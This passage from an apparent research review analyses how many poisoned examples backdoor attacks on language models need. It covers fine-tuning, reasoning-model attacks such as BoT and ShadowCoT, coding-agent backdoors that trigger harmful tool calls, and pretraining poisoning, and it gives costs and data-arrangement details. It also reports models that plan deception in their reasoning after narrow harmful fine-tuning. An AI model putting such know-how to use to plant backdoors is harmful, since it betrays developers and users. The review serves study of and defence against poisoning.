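With 1,000 training examples, ln n is 6.9, so 0.86^β must equal 0.0105, which makes β about 30. With 100,000 examples, ln n is 11.5 and β is about 34. A hundredfold increase in the dataset multiplies ln n by only five thirds, and each additional poisoned example reduces 0.86^β by 14%, so three or four more offset the increase. The number of poisoned examples needed therefore grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of n.

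The equation for the language switch in GPT-3.5 is ASR = (2/n)^(0.9^β), and ASR grows in the same way. The table shows what both equations imply for an ASR of 80%.

| Training examples | Llama, fitted count | Fitted count as share of data | GPT-3.5, fitted count | GPT-3.5, measured count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 | 3% | 32 | 50 to 90 |
| 10,000 | 32 | 0.32% | 35 | 50 to 90 |
| 100,000 | 34 | 0.034% | 37 | 50 to 90 |

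The GPT-3.5 equation gives counts well below the measured ones. The Llama equation can never exceed 86%, although one of the Llama models had an ASR of 96%. The equations are therefore useful for describing the shape of the relationship but unreliable for estimating its level. Souly and colleagues warn that small changes to the data, or to the operations that the search may use, can produce a different equation. The experiments also did not test datasets larger than 100,000 examples. The main finding does not depend on the equations, though, because the measured range for GPT-3.5 was the same at every dataset size.

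### Learning rate and order

The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, affected the number of poisoned examples needed much more than the amount of clean data did. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 1,000 examples at different learning rates. An ASR above 80% took 90 poisoned examples at the lowest rate and 20 at the highest, which was 16 times larger. Attacks on Llama also needed more poisoned examples at lower learning rates, presumably because each one changes the model less.

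The developer chooses the learning rate, so an attacker who supplies data cannot know exactly how many examples will be enough. If the examples are easy to write, the attacker can supply enough for the lowest plausible rate, though each additional example may increase the risk that the developer finds one.

Developers may also train on the same data several times. Souly and colleagues used each example once, whereas the models in some of the studies below saw every poisoned example five or ten times. Counts of poisoned examples are therefore not directly comparable across studies.

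Whether the attack works also depends on when the poisoned examples appear in training. In the experiments above, they were scattered at random. When Souly and colleagues put them all at the start of Llama's training, the attack mostly failed, because the clean training that followed wore the backdoor away. With all of them at the end, the attack worked with 100 or more poisoned examples but not with small numbers. It failed even with larger numbers if the learning rate fell steadily towards zero during training, as it does in many real runs.

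The amount of clean data matters more when the poisoned examples come at the end of training. In that case, a model that had already trained on 10,000 harmless examples needed more poison than one that had trained on 1,000. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for this, but suggest that the earlier training moves the parameters to a point where the backdoor is harder to learn. The finding that the required number of poisoned examples stays nearly constant therefore applies to shuffled data. Developers normally shuffle their data, so an attacker gets the most favourable arrangement without having to do anything.

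### Whether larger models need more poison

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, concluded that larger models are more susceptible to data poisoning. They fine-tuned 24 open-weight models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each training set had 5,000 examples, of which up to 100 (2%) were poisoned, and training made five passes through the data. Larger models generally picked up harmful behaviour faster, except in Google's Gemma-2 family, where larger models appeared to be less susceptible.

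Only one of the three datasets in that study contained a backdoor, which taught models to write secure code in one year and vulnerable code in the next. The other two had no trigger and taught compliance with harmful requests and hostility towards a politician. Bowen and colleagues report suggestive but inconclusive evidence that larger models learn the backdoor faster. They also tried the backdoor on four OpenAI models through the company's fine-tuning service. GPT-4o mini learned it to a moderate degree with 100 poisoned examples, and the others mostly did not learn it.

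Huang and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from three models. Their results for the emotion task show how much it rests on.

| Poisoning rate | Poison count | LLaMA-7B, ASR | LLaMA-13B, ASR | LLaMA-30B, ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 160 | 28% | 70% | 51% |
| 3% | 480 | 100% | 90% | 97% |
| 5% | 800 | 98% | 100% | 50% |
| 10% | 1,600 | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| 15% | 2,400 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

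At a poisoning rate of 1%, both larger models had a higher attack success rate (ASR) than the smallest. LLaMA-30B reached an ASR of 97% at a poisoning rate of 3% but dropped to 50% at 5%, and the claim that it needs 10% is based on that drop. The figures are averages over three evaluations, which may not reflect how much results would vary between training runs. The researchers explain the trend by arguing that a larger model has more parameters to fine-tune and so needs more data. However, they used 4-bit LoRA, which trains only a small adapter.

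Bowen and colleagues also used 4-bit LoRA, so the fine-tuning method does not explain the disagreement, but the task might. A model learning to comply with all harmful requests does not have to distinguish between kinds of prompt, whereas a model learning a composite backdoor must recognise two cues in the right places and not activate the backdoor on thousands of counterexamples that contain the same cues. Huang and colleagues suspect that ASR occasionally drops because a model learns too much from the counterexamples and starts to ignore the full trigger. If larger models learn faster from all their data, they would also learn faster from the counterexamples, which could lower their ASR.

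*BackdoorLLM* offers a partial check, because one of its five attacks uses the composite trigger. Llama-2-13B was at least about as vulnerable to that attack as Llama-2-7B. From the smaller model to the larger, the ASR rose from 63% to 89% for slanted opinions and from 85% to 86% for harmful compliance, stayed at 82% for unwarranted refusals, and fell from 99% to 96% for sentiment misclassification. Averaged over all five attacks, the larger model had the higher ASR on every payload. This is only one pair of models, but it makes it unlikely that composite triggers are generally harder to plant in larger models.

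Differences in task and chance variation between runs could together explain most of the conflict. Wan and colleagues also got mixed results on model size, using three models of up to 11 billion parameters. None of this work shows that the number of poisoned examples needed grows steadily with model size. There is good evidence that it shrinks for harmful behaviour without a trigger, but only weak evidence that it does for backdoors.

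### Payloads and training stages that need more

Counts below 100 poisoned examples come from easily learned payloads and from training on direct demonstrations. Many developers also train on preference data, in which people choose the better of two answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate reward model learns to predict those choices, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

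Rando and Tramèr, in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), tried to poison preference data to plant a backdoor that would unlock harmful answers of any kind. According to Clarke and colleagues, the attack failed when less than about 5% of the data was poisoned. In a dataset of 100,000 comparisons, 5% would be 5,000 examples, far more than Souly and colleagues needed for direct fine-tuning on a dataset of that size. One plausible reason is that the poison can affect the language model only through the reward model's scores. But the 5% figure may not apply to larger datasets. Souly and colleagues include this study among those that did not measure the effect of changing the mixture of poisoned and clean data, so the attack could require a fixed number of poisoned examples rather than a fixed percentage.

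Backdoors that make a model act can also require many examples. Coding agents act through tool calls, which are structured requests that the surrounding software executes, for instance by running a command. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen3.5 models, with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters, to issue a harmful tool call when the agent read something containing the trigger. Their clean data was about 2,400 solved coding tasks. They added roughly 600 or 1,200 poisoned examples (25% or 50% of the clean data) and an equal number of matching clean examples.

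On tasks similar to those in training, the ASR was between 86% and 100% with either 600 or 1,200 poisoned examples. On software projects that the models had not seen, it was between 33% and 63% with 600 and between 84% and 95% with 1,200. The additional examples mainly helped the backdoor work on unfamiliar projects, which is where an attacker needs it to work. The larger model was not consistently easier or harder to backdoor. Fewer than 600 examples might be enough for familiar tasks, since the researchers tested no poisoning rate below 25%.

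These examples also take more compute to produce than questions and answers, because each one records an agent working through a task over many steps. Syros and colleagues generated the records with a 122-billion-parameter model. The attack also depended on the examples including reasoning about the trigger and payload. When they removed that reasoning, the ASR on unfamiliar projects fell to 1% for the smaller model and 0% for the larger, even with 1,200 poisoned examples.

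Fine-tuning on this data made both models worse at ordinary coding. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the smaller model's score fell from 43% to 38% and the larger one's from 54% to 47%. Syros and colleagues tried to reverse the loss with a short second stage of reinforcement learning, using four data-centre GPUs per model. This raised the smaller model's score to 41% but left the larger one's at 47%, although the larger model came close to its original performance excluding tasks that timed out. An attacker who only supplies data cannot add this stage and would have to hope that the developer's own training hides the loss.

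### When clean data makes the poison stronger

Adding clean data did little to weaken the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted. Clarke and colleagues show that a backdoor can need clean data to work. Their poisoned lists of numbers did not teach a model to answer in German until they added clean lists. When they fixed the training set at 30,000 lists, the attack success rate (ASR) peaked at 59% with 30% of the lists poisoned, and was zero with all of them poisoned.

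Qwen3-8B began to learn the backdoor at about 500 poisoned lists alongside 100,000 clean ones. That is several times the 50 to 90 poisoned examples that GPT-3.5 needed to learn to switch to German, even though Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for ten passes through the data. The experiments used different models and different kinds of poisoned data. The examples for GPT-3.5 contained German answers, whereas the lists contained only numbers. An attacker who hides the payload this thoroughly will probably need more examples.

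The effect also occurs with data other than lists of numbers. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer with obsolete 19th-century bird names whenever the trigger was present. With 600 such examples alone, at most 10% of the models' answers to unrelated questions with the trigger sounded as if they came from the 19th century. After the researchers added 20,000 examples with modern names and no trigger, the share rose to 72% for Qwen3-8B and 77% for Gemma-3-4b.

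Another experiment used examples in which an assistant games the test that decides whether its work is good enough. The trigger was an instruction that asked for this behaviour, and the payload was harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. With 970 poisoned examples and no clean ones, Qwen3-8B gave such answers to 6.7% of triggered prompts, up from 4.3% before training. Replacing 80% of the poisoned examples with clean ones, which left 194 poisoned examples, raised the figure to 15.7% with the same amount of training.

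Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a ridge regression, a standard statistical model that fits data while penalising large coefficients. The model has to decide how much of the German, say, to attribute to the task (continuing a list) and how much to the trigger. Call these amounts t and g. In the simplest case, where the clean and poisoned tasks are identical, fitting the model means minimising

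n_p(1 − t − g)² + (n_c + a)t² + c·g²

where n_p is the number of poisoned examples and n_c the number of clean ones. Every poisoned example contains both the task and the trigger, so the first term is smallest when t and g add up to 1. Clean examples contain the task without any German, so they push t towards zero. The constants a and c represent the penalty, which keeps the model close to its original behaviour. Clarke and colleagues assume that a is much smaller than c, because the task makes up most of each example and the trigger is only a name. It is therefore easier for the model to attribute the German to the task.

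An ordinary conversation with the trigger contains no list of numbers, so the amount of German in it depends only on g. Setting the derivatives of the expression to zero gives

g = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + n_c))

Clarke and colleagues illustrate this with a = 50 and c = 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, g is 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean examples shrinks the last term from 30 to 0.015 and raises g to 0.76. Raising the number of poisoned examples to 100,000 without adding clean data leaves g at about 0.03, because the last term is still 30. With only 50 poisoned examples, c/n_p is 30, so g cannot exceed about 0.03 however much clean data is added. The formula thus reproduces the need for both a minimum number of poisoned examples and some clean data.

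For clean data that only partly resembles the poison, Clarke and colleagues multiply n_c by a similarity score between 0 and 1. This fits their finding that general instruction data could not replace the clean lists. They chose the constants for illustration, so the close match with the measured 72% is not a test of the theory. The regression also does not explain why Gemma-3-4b learned the backdoor from about 50,000 poisoned lists without any clean data. The language-model experiments covered only two small models and almost always used LoRA.

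The theory helps explain why clean data had so little effect in Souly and colleagues' experiments. The poisoned examples showed the payload directly, in the same kind of prompt as the tests, so the model did not have to transfer a behaviour from one task to another. Even the smallest datasets contained hundreds of clean examples, which may have provided enough contrast.

Clean examples that resemble the trigger increase the number of poisoned examples needed. For each poisoned example, Bowers and colleagues added a correctly labelled one with a slightly altered trigger, so that the classifier would not start passing other suspicious requests. The number of poisoned examples needed for a reliable backdoor rose from 32 to 256. In the regression, such counterexamples would act like a larger c, since they are evidence that something very like the trigger does not produce the payload. If c increases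 eightfold, n_p must do the same to keep c/n_p constant.

The attacker had a reason to use the counterexamples despite this drawback, because without them the backdoored classifier became easier to fool with other tricks, which testers might have noticed. Bowers and colleagues found that they could also reduce this problem by making 1% of the training data correctly labelled examples of such tricks, and 32 poisoned examples were still enough. Many developers would include examples of this kind anyway.

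## Backdoors that target a model's reasoning

Most poisoned examples in the fine-tuning studies above pair a trigger with a short answer. An attacker who wants to change how a model reasons may also have to supply the reasoning, and one chain of thought can be thousands of tokens long. Hu and colleagues criticize passive backdoors for needing "numerous targeted examples" and careful tuning, and attacks on reasoning are a test of that criticism.

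### The size and price of a reasoning example

*BoT* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an associative attack called Breaking of Thought, which makes a model skip its reasoning when the trigger is present. The paper's measurements show that reasoning makes up most of a reasoning model's output. A backdoored DeepSeek-R1-7B, a small open-weight reasoning model, produced an average of 1,487 tokens without the trigger and 18 with it.

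These lengths roughly indicate how long training examples are. Suppose every question has 100 tokens and the attacker trains on 200 poisoned and 200 clean examples. The last row of the table uses outputs of 10,000 tokens. Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated*, say that chains of thought in training data often have between 4,096 and 20,000 tokens.

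| Content of the poisoned examples | Tokens, poisoned | Tokens, clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger and an 18-token answer | 23,600 | 317,400 | 341,000 |
| Trigger, reasoning and answer (1,487 tokens) | 317,400 | 317,400 | 634,800 |
| Trigger, reasoning and answer (10,000 tokens) | 2,020,000 | 2,020,000 | 4,040,000 |

Including the reasoning makes the poisoned examples 13 times as long but less than doubles the size of the training set. An associative attack on a reasoning model also needs clean examples with full reasoning, because otherwise the model might stop reasoning on ordinary prompts.

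Training takes little compute even with long reasoning chains. Three passes over the largest dataset with LoRA would take about 15 minutes on one H100 for a 7-billion-parameter model, plus some time for attention. Memory is a bigger problem. Foerster and colleagues used eight 40 GB A100 GPUs to fine-tune a 32-billion-parameter model, and in an early version of their attack they had to split every example longer than 9,000 tokens.

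The attacker also needs a source of reasoning text. Zhu and colleagues took examples from a public dataset and deleted the reasoning from 200 of them, so they did not have to generate any. A commercial model priced at $10 per million tokens could write 2 million tokens of new reasoning for $20. Foerster and colleagues instead had their own model reason through each problem, which took about eight hours for 210 poisoned examples, or more than two minutes each. If all eight GPUs were busy throughout, this used 64 GPU-hours, which would cost $160 at $2.50 per GPU-hour.

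Training then took about five hours (40 GPU-hours, or $100). This is more than 400 times the GPU time that AutoBackdoor needed to train a model a quarter of the size on short answers. Foerster and colleagues also spent up to 17 hours testing each backdoored model, longer than they spent making the examples and training combined. An attacker who had to try several designs would face that delay each time.

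### How many of the surveyed methods train a model

An appendix to Hu and colleagues' survey lists 26 attacks and how each one inserts its backdoor into the model. The table below groups the attacks by method.

| Class | Attacks | Train the model | Search for a trigger or suffix | Use only prompts or retrieved documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Associative | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Passive | 10 | 7 | 0 | 3 |
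| Active | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Eleven of the 16 associative and passive attacks train the model, which supports the survey's statement that such attacks usually do. Like section 7.3, the appendix gives no measurements of the resources used, so it shows how common training is among these attacks but not that the training requires a lot of resources.

Sources disagree on how to classify one of the 11, *SABER* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2024), which attacks models that reason before they write code. Hu and colleagues list it as fine-tuning, but *Thought-Transfer* (2026), a study of poisoning attacks on reasoning models, groups it with attacks that use demonstrations in the prompt and leave the weights unchanged. Foerster and colleagues describe an arrangement that could fit both labels. The attacker tunes one model to write flawed reasoning, and the victim pastes that model's output into another,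 unmodified model that writes the code. Jin and colleagues report results at several poisoning ratios, which suggests that at least one model trains on poisoned data. If SABER were counted as prompt-only, ten of the 16 attacks would still involve training a model.

### Five attacks compared

Three attacks besides BoT and Foerster and colleagues' have enough published detail to compare their compute and data requirements. In *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) trained a model to behave as if a hidden instruction accompanied every question on a chosen topic. In *BadReasoner*, Yi, Fei and colleagues (2025) made reasoning models think for longer than necessary, which raises the operator's computing bill. In *ShadowCoT*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) made models reason fluently towards a wrong answer.

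| Attack and class | Models | Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Training | Result with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual Prompt Injection (associative) | Alpaca, 7 billion parameters | 520 | About 51,500 | Alpaca's standard fine-tuning script, 3 passes | 32% to 72% of answers negative, depending on the topic |
| BoT (associative) | Five reasoning models, 7 to 32 billion | 200 | 200 | LoRA, 3 passes, A6000 GPUs (number not disclosed) | ASR of 93% to 100% for skipping the reasoning |
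| BadReasoner (passive) | Five reasoning models, 7 to 32 billion | 200 | 100 | LoRA, 5 passes, A800 GPU with 80 GB | No ASR reported; reasoning about 2 to 5 times as long |
| ShadowCoT (passive) | Four models, 1.5 to 7 billion | Over 12,000 | Not disclosed | Three stages, four RTX 3090 GPUs | Average ASR of 91% for a wrong answer |
| Foerster and colleagues (passive) | Qwen, 32 billion | 210 | 1,000 | LoRA, 10 passes, eight A100 GPUs, about 5 hours | Reasoning diverted in 64% of tests, final answer in 14% |

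The results column is not a ranking of the attacks, because each paper defines success differently. Making a model omit its reasoning is also much easier than making it reason toward a particular mistake.

### Associative attacks

Virtual Prompt Injection needed little data. Language models wrote both the questions and the slanted answers for its poisoned examples. With 52 of these examples, 0.1% of the training set, the share of negative answers on one topic rose from 0% to 40%. Ten times as many raised it only to 45%. When Yan, Yadav and colleagues gave the hidden instruction openly to the stronger model that had written the poisoned answers, 44% of its answers on that topic were negative. The backdoor was therefore about as effective as the open instruction, and more poisoned data could hardly have helped.

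The experiments attacked Alpaca, an early instruction-following model that does not reason at length, so the low count is weak evidence about reasoning models. The attack's classification is also debatable. Hu and colleagues call it associative, but it fits their definition of a passive backdoor at least as well, because the model follows a planted instruction.

BoT is better evidence on reasoning models, and the attack needed few resources. Zhu and colleagues tried supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one of two responses to the same prompt. Supervised fine-tuning gave an ASR of 93% to 98%. Direct preference optimisation raised this by about three percentage points on average, but each of its examples has two responses to process. The payload greatly reduced accuracy on hard questions. The backdoored DeepSeek-R1-7B solved 93% of a set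 of competition-style mathematics problems without the trigger and 25% with it. Accuracy fell only slightly on basic problems, since the model could answer most of them without reasoning.

BoT poisoned half of its training examples. When Zhu and colleagues varied that share, low shares limited the attack success rate, and high shares made the model skip its reasoning on clean prompts too.

### Passive attacks with few examples and with many

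BadReasoner is the clearest evidence that passive attacks can work with little data. Its trigger has adjustable strength, and a stronger trigger produces longer reasoning. In their main experiments, Yi and colleagues used 100 poisoned examples for each of two strengths. When they tried fewer on DeepSeek-R1-7B, 20 per strength were enough, for a total of 40 poisoned examples alongside 100 clean ones. They used DeepSeek-Chat, a commercial model, to write the longer reasoning by expanding correct solutions from existing datasets. They trained with ordinary LoRA settings, and even the largest model's 16-bit weights, at about 64 GB, fit on the 80 GB card.

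The examples required little compute partly because their reasoning was short. The original solutions rarely exceeded 500 tokens, and training on them seems to have made the models much terser. On competition-style mathematics problems, the backdoored DeepSeek-R1-7B averaged 254 tokens without the trigger and 859 with the stronger trigger. Zhu and colleagues measured nearly 2,000 tokens for the unmodified model, though on different questions. The "overthinking" model may therefore have needed less compute to run than the unmodified one.

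The backdoored model was also much worse at mathematics than the original. Without the trigger, it solved 45% of a sample of these problems, while Zhu and colleagues report that the original solved 93% of the full set. A version that Yi and colleagues trained on clean data solved 38% of the sample, so the backdoor itself did not cause the loss. Still, a developer who compared the backdoored model with the original would have reason to reject it. An attacker who wanted to preserve the model's ability would probably need longer and better examples, which cost more to make and to train on.

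At the other extreme, Zhao, Wu and colleagues built more than 12,000 flawed chains of reasoning for ShadowCoT, covering four kinds of task from school arithmetic to formal logic, and checked more than 3,000 of them by hand. They fine-tuned selected parts of the model's attention mechanism, then used reinforcement learning to make the flawed reasoning more varied and natural. People filtered the results, and the model was trained on those that passed. They also added components that altered the model's internal signals as it wrote.

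Human labour was probably the largest expense. At two minutes per chain, checking 3,000 chains would take 100 hours. The amount of text was small, because the published examples have only a few short steps. If each example took up 150 tokens including its question, 12,000 examples would contain 1.8 million tokens, less than the 2.1 million in 210 examples of 10,000 tokens each.

The elaborate training raised ASR only slightly over plain LoRA. On Mistral-7B, the full method reached 91%, compared with 88% for plain LoRA and 93% for full fine-tuning. The full method trained about 10 million parameters, compared with 80 million for LoRA, but an attacker who can already run LoRA gains little from this reduction. Zhao, Wu and colleagues did not report how the ASR changed with fewer examples, so the attack may need fewer than the 12,000 they used.

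Their results also need some caution because the ASR counts every wrong answer to a triggered question, including mistakes a clean model would have made. The clean Mistral-7B got about 11% of the questions wrong. The paper also reports inconsistent figures for the same model on school arithmetic, with an ASR of 77% in its main results but 91% in its comparison with other attacks.

The backdoor was fairly specific to the task it was trained on. Mistral-7B, trained on one kind of task, had an ASR of 88% to 92% on that task and 21% to 33% on the others, and part of the lower figure must be ordinary error. An attacker who wants wrong answers on many kinds of task would therefore need examples for each. The survey's phrase "targeted examples" is accurate in this respect.

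In the same comparison, SABER reached an average ASR of 80%. Jin and colleagues report 62% and 64% on two sets of coding problems after applying an automatic filter meant to remove the triggers. Their percentages are all multiples of 1/21 on one set and 1/22 on the other, which suggests that each is based on a small number of problems.

### Backdoors without reasoning examples, and backdoors in agents

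Some attacks change a model's reasoning even though the poisoned examples contain no reasoning. Hu and colleagues classify *Thought Crime* (Chua and colleagues, 2025) as a passive attack that uses fine-tuning, and list its models as Qwen3 and GPT-4.1. In that study, reasoning models trained on harmful behaviour in narrow areas such as medical advice went on to plan deception in their chains of thought, although the data contained no examples of this. An attacker who wants only generally harmful reasoning may therefore not need to write any chains of thought, but one who wants a particular flawed argument cannot rely on this effect.

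Training examples for agents are usually longer, because each one records a series of thoughts, actions and results. Yang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Watch Out for Your Agents!*, poisoned such records and tested the attack on two collections of agent tasks, AgentInstruct and ToolBench. They point out that a backdoor can change the agent's final result, or change only the intermediate steps and leave the result correct. They found every form of the attack highly effective.

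Jiao, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Trust Embodied Agents?*, fine-tuned models that control vehicles and household robots in simulation. In one version of the attack, the trigger is a situation rather than a word. The backdoored model compares its surroundings with the planted situation as part of its reasoning, and if they match, it generates reasons for the harmful action. In one driving example, this reasoning led it to accelerate past an obstacle.

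Hu and colleagues say that attacks on agents usually need varied, high-quality training data to work consistently. Syros and colleagues' results with poisoned coding agents support this. The backdoor hardly ever worked on unfamiliar projects unless the training examples included reasoning about the trigger.

### Poisoning only the reasoning

Foerster and colleagues tested whether an attacker could change a model's answers by poisoning only the chains of thought in its training data, leaving the questions and final answers correct. They expected these examples to be hard to spot because genuine chains of thought are full of detours and false starts.

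The trigger was a particular mathematical problem, however the user worded it. Each poisoned example contained reasoning that started with one problem, replaced it with another as if the two were equivalent, and ended with a solution to the second. Different examples linked different pairs in a sequence of four problems. The researchers hoped the model would combine these links and shift from the first problem to the last, although no single example showed the whole sequence.

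They added the poison to 1,000 clean examples and tested each model on 400 questions with numbers that did not appear in the poisoned data. They counted the reasoning as diverted only if it ended on the wrong problem, so a passing mention of that problem did not count. The table lists the poisoned examples as three sets, one for each link.

| Poisoned examples | Poisoning rate | Reasoning diverted | Final answer changed |
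|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2.9% | 0% | 0% |
| 60 | 5.7% | 10% | 3% |
| 90 | 8.3% | 24% | 6% |
| 120 | 10.7% | 31% | 5% |
| 150 | 13.0% | 58% | 12% |
| 180 | 15.3% | 58% | 13% |
| 210 | 17.4% | 64% | 14% |

The poison changed the reasoning quite reliably. The highest rate of diversion was 64%, or 85% without the quarter of test questions that concerned the last problem in the sequence, which had no onward link. However, the model seldom followed more than one link in succession. It followed two in at most 9% of the tests for any pair of problems, and all three in at most 3%. With two other sets of problems, about intervals and sequences of numbers, 210 examples diverted the reasoning in 41% and 36% of tests and changed the answer in 9% and 8%.

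Foerster and colleagues offer two main explanations for the low rate of changed answers. The first is that reasoning lets a model notice and correct a mistake. But they found that the model argued openly about whether the two problems were the same in only 17 of 680 chains, far too few to account for the gap. The second is that the written reasoning often has little influence on the answer. The model tended to return to the original problem at the special tokens that mark where the reasoning ends and the answer begins.

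The training data may have taught the model to ignore its reasoning, because every poisoned example showed reasoning about the wrong problem followed by the right answer. Foerster and colleagues acknowledge this, and one of their further experiments supports it. When they also poisoned the answers in the examples for the last link, the model gave the wrong kind of answer in 84% of tests for that link. For the other two links, whose training answers were still correct, the figure stayed at 14%. Changes that left all the answers clean raised the overall rate to at most 19%.

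These results support a narrower conclusion than the paper's title suggests. Reasoning makes it hard to corrupt an answer through the chain of thought alone, but it offers much less protection when the attacker also poisons the answers, as in ShadowCoT. Poisoning the answers makes the attack somewhat easier to detect, because a developer can check an answer more easily than a long argument.

Checking the arguments is also slow. Foerster and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1 to look for logical breaks in the training examples. It flagged 64% of the poisoned examples in one set, but also 44% of the clean ones. Each check took about 45 seconds, so checking 420 examples one at a time took more than five hours. Long reasoning examples therefore add to the defender's work as well as the attacker's.

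### Whether passive attacks need many targeted examples

The amount of data a passive attack needs varies widely across the papers, largely because the payloads differ. Forty examples were enough to teach a model to think for longer, which is a single habit that applies to any question. Convincing errors differ between arithmetic, logic and general knowledge, and ShadowCoT used thousands of examples to cover them. Foerster and colleagues needed 150 or more examples to divert the reasoning in most tests, and even 210 seldom changed the answer. Hu and colleagues' description applies to the harder payloads but not to the whole class of attacks.

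The attacks also differed in how much careful tuning they needed. BadReasoner worked with common LoRA settings, but Foerster and colleagues went through several designs before one worked well, a process that takes time and skill. Their simplest design had no effect with up to 40 examples for each pair of problems. Making the examples and training the model for the finished attack would still have cost at most about $260 in GPU time. They used LoRA because they considered the original training method, which needed 16 H100 GPUs, too expensive.

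The comparison applies mainly to attackers who publish a model. Poisoned examples made up 17% of Foerster and colleagues' largest training set, 50% of BoT's and 67% of BadReasoner's, and a supplier of fine-tuning data would rarely control so much. None of these three studies added clean data while holding the number of poisoned examples fixed, so they cannot show whether 40 or 210 examples would still work among 100,000 clean chains of thought. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the training data for short answers, but nobody has shown the same for corrupted reasoning.

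The models tested also limit the comparison. The largest in the five-attack table has 32 billion parameters, and three of ShadowCoT's four are older models without special training in reasoning. Evidence on the effect of model size is mixed. BoT's ASR with supervised fine-tuning fell from 98% on the 7-billion version of DeepSeek-R1 to 93% on the 32-billion version, which Zhu and colleagues take as a sign that larger models resist better. Zhao, Wu and colleagues argue, by contrast, that models with stronger reasoning follow a corrupted chain more faithfully. But the models Zhao, Wu and colleagues tested differ in design and training as well as in ability, and BoT still worked on most triggered prompts in the larger model. Neither result shows how many examples it would take to backdoor a much larger reasoning model.

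## How much poisoned text pretraining takes

The assumption that an attacker controls a fixed share of the pretraining data, often 0.1%, goes back to Zhang, Rando and colleagues' *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024). They trained models of every size on the same 100 billion tokens, so a 0.1% share was always 100 million tokens. If the training data grows with the model, 0.1% soon becomes a very large amount of text.

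The table shows this for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter and for Llama 3, which Meta trained on 15 trillion tokens, according to *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025). It assumes poisoned documents of 1,680 tokens, the average length in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

| Model | Training tokens | 0.1% in tokens | 0.1% in documents | 250 documents as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
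| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 12 million | 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 40 million | 24,000 | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 140 million | 83,000 | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 260 million | 155,000 | 0.00016% |
| Llama 3 | 15 trillion | 15 billion | 8.9 million | 0.0000028% |

Writing this much text is affordable. At $10 per million tokens, a commercial language model could generate 260 million tokens for $2,600 or 15 billion for $150,000. Getting the 155,000 or 8.9 million documents into a developer's dataset would be harder.

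### The 72-model experiment

Souly and colleagues tested the fixed-share assumption by pretraining models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller models on half and twice that amount, for eight combinations of model and dataset size. For each combination, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They trained each of the 24 configurations three times with different random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

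The payload was gibberish. Anthropic explains that researchers can test for gibberish during pretraining or as soon as it ends, whereas they can measure many other payloads reliably only after fine-tuning the model for a particular task. This made the experiment simpler, but a model has to learn very little to produce random text.

The researchers measured the gibberish by its perplexity, which is

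perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log P(xₜ | xₜ₋₁, …, x₁))

for a text of T tokens. If every token in a text had a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity would be 50. Fluent text has a low perplexity because most of its tokens are fairly predictable. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 ordinary excerpts with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They considered an increase of more than 50 a successful attack.

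The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded at every size with 250. In Anthropic's charts, training with 250 poisoned documents ended with an increase in perplexity of about 240 for the 600-million-parameter model and 400 or more for the larger models. With 500 documents, the final increase was between about 355 and 460 for all four sizes.

The charts also show when each model learned the backdoor. In the runs with 250 poisoned documents, the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter models began to produce gibberish 55% to 60% of the way through training, after training on roughly 140 to 150 of those documents. The 2-billion-parameter model started after about 110 and the smallest after about 190. In the runs with 500, all four started after roughly 100 to 125. The minimum is therefore probably between 100 and 250, but the researchers tested no counts in that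 range. The charts give no sign that larger models needed more poisoned documents.

The 13-billion-parameter model had about 22 times as many parameters as the smallest model and was trained on about 22 times as much data, so comparing them doesn't separate the effect of model size from the effect of data. The number of poisoned documents needed could stay constant because neither matters, or because more clean data weakens the backdoor while a larger model learns it from fewer examples. Souly and colleagues accept that these two effects may be cancelling out.

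Training models of the same size on half and twice the usual data helps separate the effect of dataset size from that of model size. The 600-million-parameter model began to produce gibberish after about 150 to 250 poisoned documents on all three dataset sizes. This suggests that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the data, at least in small models and over a fourfold range of data.

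### Rate, density and order

Souly and colleagues tested a wider range of conditions with experiments that needed less compute. They resumed pretraining the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, trained it to switch from English to German, and varied how the poison was mixed into the data. In one set of runs, with poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, the attack success rate (ASR) depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen so far, and hardly at all on how much clean text came between them.

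The backdoor took more poisoned examples to implant when they were packed more densely into batches, the groups of text on which a model trains. Pythia's batches contain 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens each. At each step, the training algorithm averages the changes computed from the whole batch and adjusts the parameters once. Souly and colleagues poisoned 10%, 25% or 50% of a batch, and included such a batch at every step, every second step or every fifth.

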